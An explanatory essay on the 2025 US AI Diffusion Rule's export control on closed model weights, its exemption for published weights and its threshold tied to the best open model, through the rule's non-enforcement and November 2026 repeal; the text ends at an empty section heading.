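# The Open-Weight Exemption and Moving Threshold in the 2025 US Rule on AI Model Weights

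## What the January 2025 rule controlled and what became of it

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was a January 2025 US regulation that put the weights of certain advanced AI models under export control for the first time. It was written by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Most of the rule concerned computer chips, and only a short part dealt with weights. Two provisions in that part made the control depend on which weights developers had made public. One exempted weights that anyone could download, and the other exempted closed models trained with less computation than a developer would need to match the best downloadable model. In May 2025,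 two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It removed the control on weights from its regulations in November 2026.

### Weights, training operations and licences

A language model is a mathematical structure containing billions of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs text or other data through the model and, after each batch, adjusts the weights to bring the output a little closer to the desired one. Anyone who has the trained model's weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help, and can train it further for purposes the developer never intended. The weights are also easy to copy, and nobody can recall the copies.

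BIS counted weights as open once they were "published", a term already in the EAR that means available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. R1 was an open-weight model because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, let anyone download and pass on its weights a week after BIS issued the rule. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-4 on servers it controlled and sold access through a website and a programming interface. GPT-4 was therefore a closed-weight model no matter how many people used it, because customers received its answers and not its weights.

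Training operations are the arithmetic steps performed over a whole training run. BIS treated their total as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's summary of the rule. The Biden administration's October 2023 executive order on AI had used the same kind of measure, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each running continuously at 10^15 operations a second, would take nearly four months to reach it.

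An export licence is government permission for a transaction. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, describes how licensing works. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce keeps a list of controlled items and can require a licence before anyone exports one, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. The exporter applies, and BIS reviews the application under a stated policy that may favour approval or refusal. The exporter doesn't need to apply if the transaction meets the fixed conditions of a licence exception. Model weights can be exported by file transfer, without a physical shipment.

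### The control on closed weights

BIS added an entry numbered 4E091 to the control list. It covered the weights of closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the base threshold, with a separate test for closed models that a developer had built on top of open ones. (The agency's own press release, BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), put the line at 10^26 "or more", a difference unlikely ever to matter to a real model.)

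The entry probably covered no models at first. Perkins Coie estimated that the threshold was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, and concluded that the control would not affect any existing model. Developers of closed models often don't disclose how much computation they use for training, so the figure is uncertain, but the twofold margin leaves room for error.

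Sending controlled weights to any other country, including Britain and Canada, would have required a licence or a licence exception. The treatment of each export depended mainly on where the recipient was headquartered. The rule listed 19 countries: the United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS chose the other 18 because their governments had measures against diversion and their economies gave firms reason to put AI models to profitable use. If the recipient was headquartered anywhere else, BIS would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial, which in practice means refusal unless the applicant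 can make an unusual case.

Licence Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization, the only exception available for model weights, let companies headquartered in the listed countries receive controlled weights without applying for a licence. The rule's text, which the AI policy archive AGORA reproduces in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), allowed them to receive the weights anywhere except Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. The company had to store the weights in a facility that met three paragraphs of the security guidelines BIS had written for approved foreign data centres, but the facility itself did not need that approval. Those paragraphs covered baseline security for chips and data, AI-specific cybersecurity, and the vetting and conduct of staff.

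Whether a company could use the exception depended on where it was headquartered. An American company, for example, could have placed controlled weights in its own data centre in India without applying to BIS, so long as the building met the security conditions. An Indian company could not have used the exception to receive the same weights at its London office, and a licence application would have faced the presumption of denial. The security conditions governed where the weights could be stored and did not widen the set of companies that could hold them.

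Export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even when it happens inside the United States. Without an exemption, an AI laboratory might have needed permission from BIS before letting its own foreign engineers handle the weights. Perkins Coie notes that the rule exempted permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the listed countries.

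A control on exports from the United States would have done little about models trained elsewhere. BIS therefore wrote a foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to items made abroad with American technology. Under the new section 734.9(l), foreign-made weights fell under the EAR, regardless of destination, if they met the description in 4E091 and were produced at a facility whose plant, or a major component of it, consisted of specified advanced chips or computers that were themselves subject to the EAR. A closed model above the threshold that a company trained in the Gulf on controlled Nvidia chips would have needed the same American authorisation for export as one trained in Texas.

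BIS also warned cloud companies that rent out American computing power. If a customer headquartered outside the listed countries was training a model that 4E091 would cover, BIS saw a substantial risk that the finished weights would leave the country without a licence, since they are only data. It advised the cloud company to ask what the customer intended, and then either to apply for a licence or to tell the customer to do so.

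The chip controls, which drew most of the public debate, used the same list of countries. BIS required a licence for advanced chips worldwide but exempted companies based in the listed countries. It kept its presumption of denial for countries under arms embargoes. Every other country had an allocation equivalent to about 50,000 high-end processors, with some ways to obtain more.

BIS gave the same reasons for both halves of the rule. It expected more capable models to help malicious actors develop chemical or biological weapons, mount cyberattacks and carry out mass surveillance. It wanted to keep the strongest models from those actors while allied companies continued to use those models commercially.

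### From issue to repeal

BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. It took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before the change of administration, and BIS (2025) published it in the Federal Register on 15 January, at 90 FR 4544. Companies had until 15 May 2025, 120 days after publication, to comply. The deadline for the storage-security paragraphs was 15 January 2026, so companies in the listed countries could have used the licence exception for eight months before its security conditions bound them.

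None of this happened. In April 2025 seven Republican senators asked the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to withdraw the rule, arguing that it burdened American companies and would push other countries towards cheap Chinese substitutes. On 13 May BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, had told its enforcement staff not to apply it, and would issue a simpler replacement. According to Jenner & Block, the agency called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". The complaints on record were mostly about chips and the overall burden of the scheme.

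The rule legally survived the May announcement, though writers often describe the announcement as its end. GAO examined the announcement a year later and found that Commerce had issued two versions of the press release, one stating that it had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO accepted this and held that the blanket decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. Lawyers at Pillsbury pointed out that the export-control statute gives the government five years to bring a case, so a firm relying on a press release still carried some risk.

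The formal repeal took another six months. BIS sent a final rule to the White House budget office on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The official agenda had described that rule as rescinding portions of the 2025 one. Miller & Chevalier (2026) reported a plan to finish by the end of the 2026 fiscal year, on 30 September, but BIS missed that date too. The repeal came in an interim final rule, published and effective on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this rule removed most of the 2025 rule, including entry 4E091. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that it also removed section 734.9(l) and the licence exception.

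The replacement controls hardware. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that rent more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or the arms-embargoed countries. It also requires one for chips going to several other countries where BIS sees a risk of diversion. In announcing the replacement, BIS (2026) mentioned chips and servers but not weights. Because 4E091 was removed, weights no longer have their own entry on the control list.

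The weights control therefore stood unaltered for 22 months without BIS applying it. In its November 2026 rule, BIS stated that the earlier rule "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). There is no record of a developer seeking a licence under pressure of enforcement, or of BIS ruling on a disputed case, so any account of the rule's effects has to rely on its wording, the incentives it created and the models that companies later released.

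### The two provisions on published weights

The first provision exempted model weights from 4E091 if the developer had published them, regardless of how many operations the training had taken or where in the world people downloaded them. A company that had trained a model with ten times the base threshold would have needed a licence to send the weights privately to a customer in Brazil, but not to post them on a public website where anyone, including that customer, could download them.

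The second provision exempted some models whose weights stayed closed. BIS said that closed models less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model were not controlled, even above 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie, closer to the regulatory text, described the test in terms of computation. A closed model was exempt if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than the minimum needed to produce a model as good as the best open one. For example, if matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have been exempt, even though that was twice the base threshold. If someone then published a stronger model, the threshold would have risen again, and more closed models would have become exempt without any decision by BIS.

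Exempting published weights seems odd for a government worried about weights reaching a weapons programme, because published weights are the easiest to get. The threshold would also have been hard to set, since somebody would have had to decide which published model was the best and then estimate how much computation it would take to equal a model that somebody else had trained. A company that published its weights escaped the licence requirement for that model, but it might also have raised the threshold for every competitor that kept its weights closed, so it is unclear whether the rule would have encouraged or discouraged open release. It is also unclear whether a Chinese developer could have loosened an American export control simply by publishing a good enough model.

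## Why published weights were left outside the rule

BIS left published weights outside the rule partly because American export law generally leaves out technology that anyone can obtain. A developer who posted weights on a public website would therefore have needed no licence unless BIS changed the EAR's definition of "published". BIS could have changed it, since it had already made exceptions for encryption software and for files used to make guns. In January 2025 it chose not to, because it thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks at that time.

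### What the regulations count as published

Under section 734.7(a) of the EAR, unclassified technology or software is "published" once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). Examples include a newsletter to which anyone can buy a subscription, a document in a public library, a talk at a trade show open to the interested public, and a file on a website that everyone can visit. A manuscript or dataset can qualify before it is public if its author has submitted it to a journal's editors, to researchers doing fundamental research or to the organisers of an open conference, and intends it to become public if accepted.

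Technology that meets the definition of "published" is not "subject to the EAR" at all, which puts it further out of BIS's reach than an exemption from one entry on the control list would. A closed American model trained with 10^24 operations, for example, falls far below the base threshold, so 4E091 does not cover it, but BIS still has jurisdiction over its weights. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), BIS can restrict an item under its jurisdiction when it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in a country such as China or Russia. BIS cannot use that power over published weights, however capable the model is.

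BIS treated weights as technology, which is what the E in 4E091 stands for. Section 734.7, which puts published technology outside the EAR, therefore already applied to them. According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the exemption in 4E091 referred to the definition in section 734.7(a), and BIS probably included it for clarity. Deleting the exemption would have changed little for a developer who posted weights online, because section 734.7 would still have put the weights outside the EAR. To control published weights, BIS would have had to amend that section.

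Uploading weights to a server in another country looks like an export, and the weights are not yet public when they are uploaded. BIS addressed an equivalent case in questions and answers printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). A scientist wants to publish a paper in a foreign journal, on a subject that needs a licence for nearly every country, and asks whether sending the manuscript to the publisher requires one. BIS said no, because the EAR did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". The answer would have been different if the scientist's employer or sponsor had restricted publication. On the same reasoning, a developer could upload weights to a foreign hosting site for immediate public release without a licence.

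The general rule has a practical basis, since a licence requirement cannot keep published information from a foreign army. It also has a constitutional one. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog describes section 734.7 as writing First Amendment values, specifically free access to information, into export law. American sanctions law has a similar exception for "informational materials".

### The exceptions for encryption code and gun files

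BIS still controls some published files, despite the practical and constitutional reasons for exempting them. Section 734.7 has two exceptions, both for files that people value mainly for what a machine does with them.

Under paragraph (b), published encryption software in entry 5D002 of the control list remains subject to the EAR unless it meets further conditions. Publicly available object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, is exempt from the EAR only if the corresponding source code, the version that programmers write and read, satisfies section 742.15(b). In practice that section has required very little. For years developers had to email BIS and the National Security Agency the code or its web address, and since 2021 BIS has required the email only for non-standard cryptography.

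BIS added paragraph (c), which covers firearms, more recently. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) had only the encryption exception. Since 2020, BIS has also kept control of software and technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, when someone posts it online in a form ready to load into a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or similar equipment. The amendment history in eCFR shows that section 734.7 was revised again in April 2024, less than nine months before the AI rule, so the definition could be changed.

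The gun exception is a close precedent for weights. A file of machine instructions for milling a receiver may teach a reader something about gunsmithing, but most people who download it want the receiver, just as someone who downloads weights usually wants a working model. BIS did not add a third exception for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would have required a licence before anyone posted them. It also did not copy the encryption arrangement, which would have let developers publish whatever they liked as long as they notified the government. A notice would not have kept weights from anyone, but it would have given officials a list of the most powerful open releases.

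A licence requirement for publishing weights would have invited a First Amendment lawsuit, and the main precedents come from the 1990s fight over encryption. The government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an export licence to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him. It found that source code was expression and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking, with too few limits on officials' discretion. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming.

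The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that challenged the encryption controls, sums up the principle as "code is speech" and argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns. Before the rule, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) told the Commerce Department that the government might need to tailor any policy on open models to the First Amendment. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a joint comment led by CDT and Mozilla went further and warned that courts might find a constitutional problem in export controls on publishing weights. Its signatories were responding to reports that Commerce was considering such controls, so the department had notice of the legal risk.

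The precedents are weaker than EFF's summary suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the Bernstein opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the court could decide again. The Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back to the lower court without striking down the rules, and held that a judge should consider what encryption software can do when weighing the government's interest in regulating it. Weights also differ from source code, because nobody writes them line by line and a person cannot read an idea in billions of numbers. Lawfare's article therefore disputes that the source-code cases protect weights.

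Researchers do study weights and share them to test each other's findings, so the files have some role in scientific communication. BIS would also have had difficulty avoiding the procedural fault that the Ninth Circuit panel found. A developer applying to publish weights on the open internet would have been asking to send them to every country at once, including those for which BIS had promised to refuse almost every application. When BIS wrote the rule, no court had ruled on whether the First Amendment protects the publication of model weights. The legal risk gave BIS a good reason for caution, but the gun exception suggests that it was not enough by itself to make BIS exempt published weights.

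### The benefits and risks BIS weighed

In the rule's preamble, BIS judged that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay submitted to the forum LessWrong, quotes the sentence as evidence that BIS knowingly accepted a security risk. It did, but the exemption added little risk in January 2025. The same essay puts the training of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than two-fifths of the base threshold. Even without the exemption, 4E091 would probably have covered no model published by then, so the decision mainly affected models that developers had yet to release.

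BIS's decision to exempt published weights fits awkwardly with the rest of the preamble. In the opening pages, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS gave the example of a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could give non-experts the protocols and troubleshooting advice needed to make a weapon cheaply. BIS also expected AI to improve healthcare, education and food supply, but it attached those benefits to models "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions". Open weights reach people nobody has validated, and nobody can impose conditions on how those people store the weights. If the benefits depended on validation and security, BIS should have controlled open weights first.

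BIS must therefore have believed either that open models brought benefits of their own or that they were not yet dangerous enough to justify a control. Another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), had made a case for both beliefs in a July 2024 report, six months before the rule. NTIA advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, and President Biden's October 2023 order on AI had called for a report on powerful models whose weights are widely available.

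NTIA organised its analysis around marginal risk, the danger that open weights add to what people could already do with closed models, search engines, textbooks and other existing tools. Suppose an open model will explain how to culture a dangerous bacterium. If a determined person can find the same explanation in a library, or get it from a closed chatbot with a little persistence, publishing the weights has added little risk. If the open model also corrects the person's laboratory mistakes, and every closed model refuses to, the added risk could be large. NTIA applied the same comparison to benefits, so it would credit open weights only with benefits that closed models could not provide as well.

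Comparing open models with what is already available prevents a government from blaming them for dangers that exist anyway, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. An open model released a year after an equally capable closed one adds little risk if the closed one already helps criminals, but much more if the closed model's developer has been blocking their requests, because anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. Small added risks may also accumulate across releases, since every open model becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

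NTIA based its findings largely on two public events and the 332 comments it received after requesting them in February 2024. This was a sensible way to collect arguments about a new technology, but it could not establish how much an open model would help someone trying to build a weapon. Few experiments had tested that question. In the best-known result, RAND, a research institute, reported in January 2024 that the language models of the day did not measurably help people plan a biological attack, but the models it tested were much weaker than those that followed.

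The figures cited for the benefits of open weights mostly concerned access to hardware. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of the report, noted that Meta expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI processors in 2024 and to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year; leading universities had hundreds. An academic laboratory with a few hundred chips cannot train a model like Meta's, but it can download one, examine its internal workings and publish the results. Without downloadable weights, such research would need permission from the companies that own the models. NTIA was more cautious about competition. It warned that proprietary control of the best models could concentrate economic power, but called the effect of open weights on that problem uncertain. CDT had made a broader claim in its comments, inferring likely benefits from the long record of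 open-source software.

NTIA did not recommend restricting open weights. It found too little evidence to show that restrictions were needed or to rule them out for good. NTIA's *Recommendations* advised the government to collect evidence about the risks, evaluate it, and act if warranted. The agency wanted officials to keep the ability to respond quickly, and it expressly preserved the option of restricting the wide availability of weights later.

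The preamble to the AI rule took a similar position. BIS found that the benefits of open weights "currently" exceeded the risks, and said the government would keep monitoring those risks. It did not promise that the exemption would last, which may have worried developers planning releases years ahead. BIS also gave no measure of risk that would end the exemption. Developers of open models could therefore only guess what discovery would lead the government to end it, while developers of closed models at least had the base threshold to go by.

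In August 2026 the Trump administration previewed a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models before release. In *SCOOP*, a report for the Daily Signal, Mitchell (2026) wrote that open-weight models were exempt but that officials had told AI companies they were considering including them. Although the scheme had no legal connection with the 2025 rule, in both cases the government exempted open weights for the time being and left open whether to cover them later.

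BIS also protected publication in the rule's security conditions. Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 set the storage conditions for the licence exception. A requirement to stop weights from leaving a facility could, if taken literally, prevent their owner from releasing them, but the supplement contained a clause protecting "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A company could therefore secure its weights and later publish them online without breaching the guidelines. BIS aimed to prevent theft and accidental loss, and it left the decision to publish with the developer.

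### Registration forms and restrictive licences

In the simplest case, a developer puts a file on a public website and lets anyone copy it and pass it on, but many releases are more complicated. RedMonk's *Open Weight Models* (2026), an industry analysis, classed 51% of the 96 models it was tracking as open "in some fashion". Terms vary even among models from the same company, and Moonshot, a Chinese developer, licensed its K3 model more restrictively than its earlier K2. *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, an OECD article, notes that some developers share weights only under gated licences, which users must accept before downloading.

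Weights can count as published even if people must register to download them. Section 734.7 covers subscriptions that are open to any individual, and journal subscribers normally have to give a name and pay. If a developer collects email addresses but sends the download link to everyone who applies, the weights are available to the public in much the same way. A developer that chooses among applicants, for example by accepting only university researchers or refusing all applicants from certain countries, is not offering the weights to everyone who wants them.

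The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)*, a guidance page for its staff, is stricter. Its example of publicly available technology is material on a website that the public can reach "with no access controls". On that reading, even an automatic form might be a problem. The page does not bind BIS, and a ban on every access control is hard to reconcile with a regulation that allows paid subscriptions. But BIS never ruled on the point for model weights, so a cautious developer might still have removed the form before relying on the exemption.

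Selling subscriptions to a chatbot, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, does not publish the model's weights. The distinction between access and weights became important in June 2026, when Commerce issued a control on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models that treated giving someone access to an AI model as an export, an assertion Mayer Brown called novel. The Harvard Law Review essay suggested that Anthropic had "a plausible out" in section 734.7, which excludes widely disseminated software. That argument might help if the controlled item is the service customers use, but it would do little for the weights, which Anthropic has not published.

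The definition requires that there be no restrictions on further dissemination, but it does not mention restrictions on use. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 was free and worldwide, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's approval, and a separate policy prohibited military applications. A ban on military use does not stop one person from passing the weights to another, so weights under such a licence can meet the definition, even though most advocates of open-source software would refuse to call them open source.

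The wording of section 734.7 clearly suggests that weights are not published if their licence forbids recipients to pass them on. Meta set terms of that kind for its first LLaMA model, which it offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied. The weights were widely shared among academics but were not published in the section's sense. NTIA observes that some AI licences restrict both use and redistribution and that such restrictions can be hard to enforce. Poor enforcement does not obviously make the weights published, since the definition depends on whether restrictions exist.

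Some licences fall between these cases because they permit redistribution on conditions, for example that each copy carry the developer's name and the same terms. "Restrictions" on dissemination must mean something narrower than every legal limit on copying, even though any condition on passing a file along is literally a restriction. Section 734.7 expressly treats material in public libraries as published, yet copyright law forbids people to copy and distribute most of the books in them. The word probably refers to limits that keep information from reaching the public.

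A defender of the strict reading could reply that a library reader is free to repeat what a book teaches, while someone who receives weights has nothing useful to pass on except the file. That argument has some force, and nothing in the text of section 734.7 rebuts it. But BIS seems to have intended a generous reading, since its press release described exempt models simply as those with "widely available model weights". BIS regarded the Llama models as open, so it would have been strange for it to control their successors because of a naming requirement. Still, a press release does not amend a regulation, and a developer with an unusual licence would have been wise to ask BIS for a ruling.

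### Weights shared before release, leaked or stolen

Developers often give weights to a few outsiders before publishing them. A cloud company may need time to prepare its servers for the launch, and safety testers may want to examine the model while the developer can still change it. NTIA describes a longer version of this practice, called staged release, in which the developer widens access in steps and watches for problems at each one.

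The exemption fairly clearly did not cover sharing weights with commercial partners before release, because weights are published only when the public can obtain them, not when a release is planned. If the model was above the threshold, sending its weights to an Indian cloud company a week before launch would have required a licence, which BIS would presumably have refused. On launch day, the company could have downloaded the same file without a licence. A partner headquartered in Britain could have used the licence exception if its storage met the security conditions. BIS's old answer to the scientist with a manuscript would not have exempted the early transfer, because sending weights privately to a cloud company does not make them public. A developer could have complied most simply by releasing the weights to everyone at once, but it would have lost the chance to catch problems early.

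Sharing unpublished weights with outside researchers may have been easier to justify. Section 734.7 covers submissions to people doing fundamental research, and the material can include datasets, algorithms or "some other representation of knowledge", which could arguably include weights. However, the author must intend the material to become public "if accepted for publication or presentation", and a company that releases its own model has no editor to accept it. The provision is a good fit for a university team sending weights to reviewers with a conference paper, but a poor one for a company sending unreleased weights to a testing firm under a confidentiality agreement, particularly if the company might cancel the release after seeing the results.

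Leaked weights are the hardest case. About a week after Meta began sending LLaMA to approved researchers, someone put a copy on a file-sharing network, and soon anyone could download it. Meta had not agreed to this, and its licence still forbade redistribution. If a model above the threshold had later leaked, BIS would have had to decide whether weights can count as published against their owner's wishes.

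Section 734.7 does not specify who has to make technology available to the public. One could argue that a leak is enough, because the public then has the weights and the leaker has imposed no restrictions on anybody. The phrase "widely available" in BIS's press release fits that view. The practical reason for excluding published technology also applies, since a licence requirement could not retrieve the file from people who had copied it.

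The opposing argument is that a thief cannot lift the owner's restrictions. The licence or confidentiality agreement remains in force after the leak, so further dissemination of the weights is still restricted, even if thousands of people ignore the terms. The word "intentional" in Supplement No. 10 gives this argument some support, because BIS evidently had deliberate release in mind when it protected publication there. But that clause concerned data centre security and did not define "published" for the rest of the EAR.

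Whichever view is right, the person who first sent controlled weights abroad without a licence would have broken the law, since the weights were not yet public. The legal position of everyone who copied them afterwards remains unclear. If the leaked weights were still controlled, their owner would have needed a licence to send a customer in Brazil a file that the customer could already find online. If leaked weights counted as published, the owner's competitors might have gained even more than the owner, because a single theft could have changed which published model was the best and so raised the moving threshold for the whole industry.

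## How the threshold was tied to the best published model

Note 2 to entry 4E091 contained the moving threshold. It excluded a closed model from the entry if training that model had taken fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best published one, using the most efficient published methods. Capability was to be judged "according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", which are standard tests of what models can do. The official text in the Federal Register also stated that the number of operations needed "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements".

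BIS included simplified paraphrases of the test in two other provisions of the regulations. The note to section 742.6(b)(14), on how BIS would review licence applications, omits the published methods and the sentence about algorithmic improvements. Section 748.3(f), on asking BIS for a ruling, omits them too, and has "average" where Note 2 has "aggregate". AGORA reproduces both paraphrases but not entry 4E091, so a reader who relied on that copy would find a different test from the one in the entry.

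### A comparison of operations

Let N be the number of operations that Note 2 describes. The threshold T for closed models was then

T = max(10^26, N)

and 4E091 covered a closed model if its training had taken T operations or more. If N was below 10^26, the base threshold applied and Note 2 made no difference. That was probably the position in January 2025, when BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

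The test used benchmarks only to choose the published model for comparison, so nobody needed to measure what the closed model could do. If N was 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations was exempt, even if it beat every published model on every benchmark. If N was only 4 × 10^25, T was 10^26, and a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations needed a licence, even if a published model was better.

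Many summaries describe the exemption as covering closed models weaker than the best open one, which would reverse the result in both cases. The mistake comes from BIS itself, which wrote in the preamble that it would not require a licence for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model" and a page later paraphrased Note 2 as though it meant the same thing. A preamble can help to interpret an unclear regulation but cannot replace a clear one. Note 2 is clear on this point, so a developer could have relied on the count of operations.

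The two versions give the same result if the developer of the closed model uses only the most efficient published training methods. BIS had reason to doubt that leading developers did, because it attributed their lead over open models partly to "proprietary algorithmic advances", which got more capability from the same computation. Suppose N was 3 × 10^26 and a company's secret methods were three times as efficient as the published ones. The company could have used 2.9 × 10^26 operations to train a model that would have required 8.7 × 10^26 with published methods, and Note 2 would have exempted it. The exemption would therefore have covered more capable models from companies with better secret methods, and BIS had most reason to control those models.

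A direct test of capability would have had a different weakness, because a developer that wanted to avoid a licence could have made its closed model answer benchmark questions badly. A developer can't reduce the number of operations it has already used, and it can usually work out the figure from its own records. This is a good reason for counting operations, though BIS did not give it.

### Training operations as a stand-in for capability

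BIS defended the count as a proxy for performance, which it argued depends largely on the number of weights in a model, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. Researchers disagreed about the best balance between weights and data, but BIS found a general consensus that more computation produces a better model "given a fixed model architecture". It also observed that developers set a computing budget before training starts, so they would know roughly where a model would fall relative to the threshold. BIS expected that better measures might appear and committed to considering them.

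The condition about a fixed architecture matters a great deal because developers keep changing their architectures and training methods. A run of 10^26 operations in 2027 should produce a better model than a run of the same size in 2025. The base threshold would therefore have let through increasingly capable models, while growing budgets pushed more models over it.

BIS's count also left out computation used after training. Models such as DeepSeek's R1 write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems when allowed to write more. Two models with identical training totals could therefore perform quite differently depending on how much computation their users could afford.

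Under the technical notes to 4E091, a developer had to count the operations used in initial training and everything that followed, such as fine-tuning, but not those used in collecting and preparing data. BIS gave a worked example for a simple network. As each item of training data passes forward through the network, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, takes four more operations per weight, so the total is six times the number of weights times the number of items.

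Developers commonly use the same rule for language models, counting each token (a word or part of a word) as one item. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the base threshold. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. BIS counted operations, not weights, so the unused weights would presumably have added nothing to the total.

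BIS anticipated that a developer might try to keep its total down by having a large model write the training data for a smaller one. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations were spent on unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the total. If the generating model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it.

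A company might train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, using a fifth of them on unpublished text generated by its older closed model. If training the older model took 6 × 10^25 operations and generating the text took 10^24, the new model's total is 1.41 × 10^26, so 4E091 covers it unless N is higher. If the older model had been open, the total would have been 8.1 × 10^25, which is below the base threshold. When several closed models generated the data, only the one with the largest training total counted, and no operation could be counted twice.

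Note 2 used the same defined term, so the rule about generated data presumably applied to N too. That would have made N harder to calculate. The cheapest way to reach a given level of capability is often to train a model on a stronger model's answers. If the stronger model was closed, whoever estimated N would have had to include the operations used to train it, a figure its developer might never have disclosed.

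### Choosing the model to match

Note 2 required an aggregate of widely used benchmarks but named none of them and gave no method for combining their scores. Different benchmarks or weightings could change which published model ranked first. Suppose published model A scores 90 in mathematics, 50 in programming and 70 in general knowledge, while published model B scores 72 in all three. With equal weighting, B ranks first, with an average of 72 against 70. If mathematics counts double, A ranks first, with 75 against 72. If matching A would take 2 × 10^26 operations and matching B would take 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2.5 × 10^26 is exempt under equal weighting but needs a licence if mathematics counts double.

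The word "average" in section 748.3(f) suggests that BIS had a simple measure in mind, perhaps the mean of a few well-known scores. But even a mean depends on which tests are included. Developers run different benchmarks under different conditions and prefer to report the ones on which their models do well. Benchmarks also become less useful once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, because the remaining gaps in their scores reflect errors in the test more than differences between the models. Evaluators then move on to harder tests, which may rank the same models differently.

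General benchmarks were also a poor match for the chemical and biological dangers that BIS had in mind, since they mostly test mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Note 2 did not restrict the comparison to models of the same kind. If a published chatbot raised N to 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained on biological sequences with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would be exempt, even though the chatbot might be useless for the biological model's work.

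### Estimating the number of operations

N was the number of operations that a competent outsider would need to match the best published model using the most efficient published methods. It would be lower than the developer's actual total if the developer had wasted computation, and higher if the developer had released the weights but kept an unusually efficient training method secret. For example, a company might use secret methods to train an open model with 10^26 operations when matching it with the best published methods would take 2.5 × 10^26. N would then be the larger figure, so such a release could raise the threshold by more than the number of operations used to train the model.

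Nobody can observe N, because nobody has carried out the training run it describes. An estimator would probably have taken models whose developers had disclosed both their methods and their training totals, plotted benchmark scores against operations, and found where the curve reached the score of the best published model. That procedure is reasonable, but small errors in the score change N a lot, because scores rise slowly as computation increases. If ten times as many operations add ten points to the aggregate score, a two-point error changes N by a factor of about 1.6. An estimate of 3 × 10^26 could then have been as low as 1.9 × 10^26 or as high as 4.8 × 10^26, and a closed model trained with 2.5 × 10^26 operations would fall within that range.

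A published paper might report a more efficient technique that its authors had tried only on small models. Usually nobody knows whether such a technique would still save anything in a run of 10^26 operations until somebody pays for one. BIS did not say whether a method had to be proven at that scale before it could lower N.

### What happens when training becomes cheaper

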